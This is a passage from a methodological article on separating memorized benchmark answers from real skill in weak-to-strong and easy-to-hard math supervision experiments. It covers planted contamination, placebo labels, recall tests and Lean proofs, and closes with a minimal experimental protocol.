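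Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deliberately training a model on some of the test problems. Hou and colleagues did this for a different purpose, with Llama-2-7B, Pythia-12B and a small Gemma model. They first trained a clean version of each model on general instructions and 660 GSM8K training problems. They then trained that version further on a similar mix containing 660 of the 1,319 test problems, and kept the other 659 out of all the training data. Each round used only 2,500 examples, so it took little compute. They included Pythia partly because anyone can check its public training data for the test problems.

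A weak-to-strong experiment could use the same setup. The researchers would plant a random half of the test problems in one copy of the strong model, then run the whole experiment on that copy and on a clean one. Because the planted problems are chosen at random, they are on average no easier than the others. If PGR is much higher on the planted half, and only in the copy with the planted problems, recall is the likely cause.

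The size of the effect might not carry over to ordinary models, because a model probably recalls answers more easily after seeing several copies recently in fine-tuning than after seeing a few copies earlier in pretraining. The comparison also understates the effect of recall if the "clean" model had already memorized some of the test.

### A placebo for supervision

The coin-flip rewards that Shao and colleagues tested work like a placebo in a drug trial, because they show how much a model improves when its training contains no information about the answers. A weak-to-strong experiment could include a similar condition. For example, researchers could shuffle the supervisor's solutions so that each training problem comes with the solution to a different one. The student would still learn the supervisor's format and style. They could then measure PGR from the placebo's score instead of the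 supervisor's:

$$\text{PGR over placebo} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{placebo score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{placebo score}}$$

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the student trained only on solutions with wrong answers was close to a placebo. Using that student's score of 70.2% as the baseline lowers the PGR from 0.58 to 0.10. This is only a rough guide, because many steps in those solutions may have been correct.

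If the placebo works as well as the real labels, the gain didn't depend on the labels' content. It could still have come from either recall or skill, since a better answer format can bring out both. A placebo can also damage the student. A model trained on shuffled solutions might learn to ignore the question, which would make the real labels look better than they are. To guard against this, researchers should report the untrained model's score with the best prompt they can find. The placebo requires at least one more training run, and preferably several, because results with random rewards vary so much between runs.

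### Sorting the test problems by recall

To sort the problems in an old benchmark, researchers need a test that a model can pass by recall but not by skill. Partial prompts come close if researchers choose the cutoff carefully. If the prompt for the problem about Jayden stops before it gives Ernesto's age, a model can't work out the answer, 4, though it might guess it. If the prompt stops just after that, the model can guess the question and work out the answer. Wu and colleagues cut every problem at a fixed share of its length, which may partly explain why Llama3.1-8B-Instruct answered 15% of the truncated problems correctly. A better method would be to cut each problem just before a number that the solution needs.

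Another test is to ask for the answer without any working. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, compared immediate answers with step-by-step ones for 14 models on 20 datasets. They argue that a model that had memorized a benchmark's answers could give them without deriving them, so answering immediately should narrow the gap with step-by-step answering. The table shows some of their results. GSM8K-Hard contains GSM8K problems with larger numbers.

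| Model | GSM8K, steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K-Hard, steps | GSM8K-Hard, direct | MATH, steps | MATH, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 58.8% | 60.3% | 26.0% | 73.3% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.1% | 62.2% | 50.8% | 32.3% | 63.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 37.0% | 46.6% | 14.0% | 64.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 87.9% | 20.7% | 48.4% | 5.0% | 53.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-4o could have scored 58.8% on GSM8K without memorizing over half of the answers, because a strong model can add 3 to 11, halve the result and subtract 3 without writing anything down. It also gave immediate correct answers to 26.0% of the GSM8K-Hard problems, where answers memorized from the original test would rarely help. Its score there could be lower because it could no longer rely on memorized answers, but larger numbers are also harder to calculate with without writing out the steps.

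A low score on direct answers doesn't rule out recall either. Sprague and colleagues consider it unlikely that models had memorized much of GSM8K-Hard, because they did so badly on it when they answered without writing out steps. That inference is reasonable for memorized final answers, but a model that has memorized a whole solution may have to write out the steps to reach the answer. The direct-answer test therefore misses some recall, and it also counts some skill as recall. To use it on a newer model, experimenters must also turn off any reasoning the model does before it answers.

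Hou and colleagues noticed a third possible sign. They sampled 50 answers to each question and compared them with the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token. The contaminated model's samples stayed close to that answer on planted questions and varied more on others. Easy problems probably produce similar answers too, so this sign is also imperfect.

A cautious rule is to flag a problem if it fails any of these tests. Researchers should label the problems before the oversight training starts, because sorting them by whether training helped would mix newly elicited skill with recall. They should test the supervisor as well. Running the tests on fresh problems, which the model can't have seen, shows how often the tests flag a problem by mistake.

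The researchers can then report the three scores separately for flagged and unflagged problems. Here is an example with made-up numbers for a 500-problem test:

| Problems | Supervisor correct | Student correct | Ceiling correct | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 flagged | 90 (60%) | 135 (90%) | 141 (94%) | 0.88 |
| 350 not flagged | 110 (31%) | 140 (40%) | 210 (60%) | 0.30 |
| All 500 | 200 (40%) | 275 (55%) | 351 (70%) | 0.50 |

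The overall PGR suggests that weak supervision recovered half of the gap, but on problems with no sign of recall it recovered less than a third. The second figure is also less certain. If we treat the scores as independent, the student's lead of 30 problems has a 95% interval from about 5 to 55.

The flagged problems may be easier, since the supervisor got 60% of them right and only 31% of the others. On easy problems, the student and the ceiling can both score close to 100% by skill, which pushes PGR toward 1 without any recall. The direct-answer test adds to this bias because it tends to flag problems that are easy enough to solve without writing out the steps. The unflagged problems are then harder than the test as a whole, so their PGR may be too low.

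Comparing problems of similar difficulty reduces the bias. Suppose that 130 of the unflagged problems are at MATH levels 1 to 3, and the supervisor, student and ceiling solve 65, 85 and 105 of them. Of the other 220, they solve 45, 55 and 105. The PGR is 0.50 on the easier problems and 0.17 on the harder ones. If the full test has 230 easier and 270 harder problems, weighting the unflagged results to match gives a PGR of 0.33 instead of 0.30, still far below the overall 0.50. But MATH's levels describe difficulty for human students, and the flagged problems may be easier for a model even within a level. The scores of another model that researchers know hasn't seen the test would be a better guide to difficulty.

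### Why equal averages don't show that recall is gone

Methods that suppress recall while a model writes its answers can restore its average score without restoring its performance on individual questions. To detect this, Hou and colleagues, in their August 2026 paper, estimate each model's chance of solving each question from 50 sampled answers. For question $q$, let $\Delta(q)$ be the treated model's chance minus the clean model's. The usual measure and the per-question one are then

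$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_q \Delta(q)\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \left|\Delta(q)\right|.$$

The second is zero only if every question is back to its clean value.

The two measures gave very different results for LNE-blocking, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. On GSM8K, the contaminated Llama-2 averaged 32.4 points above the clean version before treatment and 2.1 points above it afterward. But the treated model still scored too high on some questions, which added 10.4 points to its average, and now scored too low on others, which subtracted 8.4, for a total error of 18.8 points.

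The per-question average also has a weakness when the clean model is poor. The clean Llama-2 solved only 21.9% of the questions on average, so a method that made the contaminated model fail every question would have an error of 21.9 points, less than the 37.9 points for no treatment. Hou and colleagues therefore group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and weight each group equally. On this final measure, LNE-blocking's error was 29.3 points, only slightly better than the 32.6 for no treatment. When the researchers planted reworded questions instead of the originals, LNE-blocking did worse than no treatment on all three models.

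Their own method, RailCap, did best, but its error was still 19.1 points. When the model returns to its most probable answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next token to that of the runner-up. Some of any measured error is noise, since two batches of 50 answers from the same clean model differed by 4.1 points per question. A bigger obstacle for oversight research is that the measure requires a clean version of the model, which outsiders don't have for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

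An average score can also hide skills that a weakly supervised student loses. Training might help the student give 60 more memorized answers while it loses the ability to solve 30 other problems, and the average would reflect only the net gain of 30. Comparing how often the student solves each problem before and after training would reveal the losses.

### Do proofs solve the problem?

Requiring proofs makes recall harder, because a proof has to justify every step, while a final answer can be a single number. Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges with experience in high-level math contests grade 5,062 proofs that models had written for 1,010 problems. On the problems from 2025 contests, requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer cut o3's accuracy by almost 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%. Since these problems were recent, many of the right answers without valid proofs probably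 came from incomplete reasoning, not recall.

Models can memorize proofs too, because official solutions to most contests are public. To see whether this mattered, Dekoninck and colleagues compared models' performance on two well-known sources, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with their performance on three obscure ones. Models did better on the obscure contests, which is the opposite of what recall alone would produce. The researchers conclude that difficulty matters more than contamination and that any contamination effect is probably small.

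The comparison supports the first conclusion better than the second. The best model correctly proved 18% of the IMO shortlist problems and 35% of the USAMO problems. On the obscure contests, it correctly proved 34% of the problems from the Zhautykov Olympiad in Kazakhstan, 64% from Bulgaria's seasonal contests and 88% from the Swiss Olympiad (only 8 problems). These contests differ so much in difficulty that recall could have added 10 percentage points to the scores on the well-known ones without changing the overall result. The Zhautykov problems are the best match, since the researchers describe them as close to IMO level, but there are only 41 of them.

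Recall seems to be less of a concern when a model grades proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues gave eight models the official solution along with the proof they had to judge, to simulate an extreme case of memorization. The models' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and no change was statistically significant. Knowing a correct proof apparently doesn't help much in finding a mistake in a different one. This is somewhat reassuring for oversight experiments in which a model judges solutions, as long as it has to judge the reasoning and not just the final answer.

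Human grading is expensive and imperfect. When two of the judges graded the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time. A proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, avoids this problem. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean for 189 programming tasks. For each task, a model can write the code, a formal specification of what the code should do, and a proof that the code meets it.

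Ye and colleagues translated 49 of the tasks from versions of MBPP problems and 59 from another published set. They adapted the other 81 from coursework by students, who could draw on sites like LeetCode. Models may well have seen the underlying problems, since Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data. Yet o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a valid proof for only 4.9%. The best specialized model proved 11.2% in one attempt. So familiarity with a programming problem seems to have helped these 2025 models very little with the proof.

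The 108 translated tasks already existed in Dafny, another language for verified programs, and many of those versions came with proofs. But Dafny's automatic solver does much of the reasoning with only hints from the programmer, while a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the steps, so a model that had memorized the Dafny version would still have to work out much of the Lean proof.

Proving a well-known theorem in Lean can mostly mean translating a known proof. For example, the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. The usual proof adds the next odd number, $2n + 1$, to $n^2$ and gets $(n+1)^2$. One model might recall this argument and translate it into Lean, while another might find it without having seen it. Lean would accept both proofs, because a proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct.

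A model may have the right idea for a proof and still fail to write it in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of 114 Putnam exam problems, while the best formal model in their comparison proved less than 19% in Lean. An experiment with formal proofs therefore measures skill at writing Lean as well as skill at math.

Proof checkers such as Lean are most useful for theorems that nobody has proved yet, because they can verify the model's proof without a reference solution. Researchers still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, since a mistake can make a hard theorem trivial. They also have to check that the theorem isn't a reworded version of a known one.

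### A minimal protocol

These steps are ordered roughly from the fewest resources required to the most. The first four need no extra training runs and are a reasonable minimum for any weak-to-strong or easy-to-hard experiment in math. Researchers also need the placebo if they claim that the content of the labels caused the gain.

1. Try several prompts on the untrained strong model and report its best score next to the trained student's. Choose the prompt on separate problems.
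2. Before training, test the strong model and any weak supervisor for recall of each test problem, using partial prompts and direct answers. If the method relies on the strong model to filter labels, test the training questions too.
3. Report the supervisor, student and ceiling scores separately for flagged and unflagged problems of similar difficulty. In an easy-to-hard experiment, do this for the hard test problems, and compare the untrained model with the ones trained on easy problems and on all problems.
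4. Test the finished models on several contests held after the release of every model involved, as Lightman and colleagues did with recent exams. If there are too few problems, add generated ones and report them separately.
5. Train placebo students on shuffled labels, with several random seeds. In an easy-to-hard experiment, shuffle the solutions to the easy problems.
6. Plant a random half of the test in a copy of the strong model and repeat the experiment, preferably with a model whose training data is public.
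7. If the claim is about reasoning and not just final answers, ask for proofs of new problems and pay experts to grade them, or state the problems in Lean.
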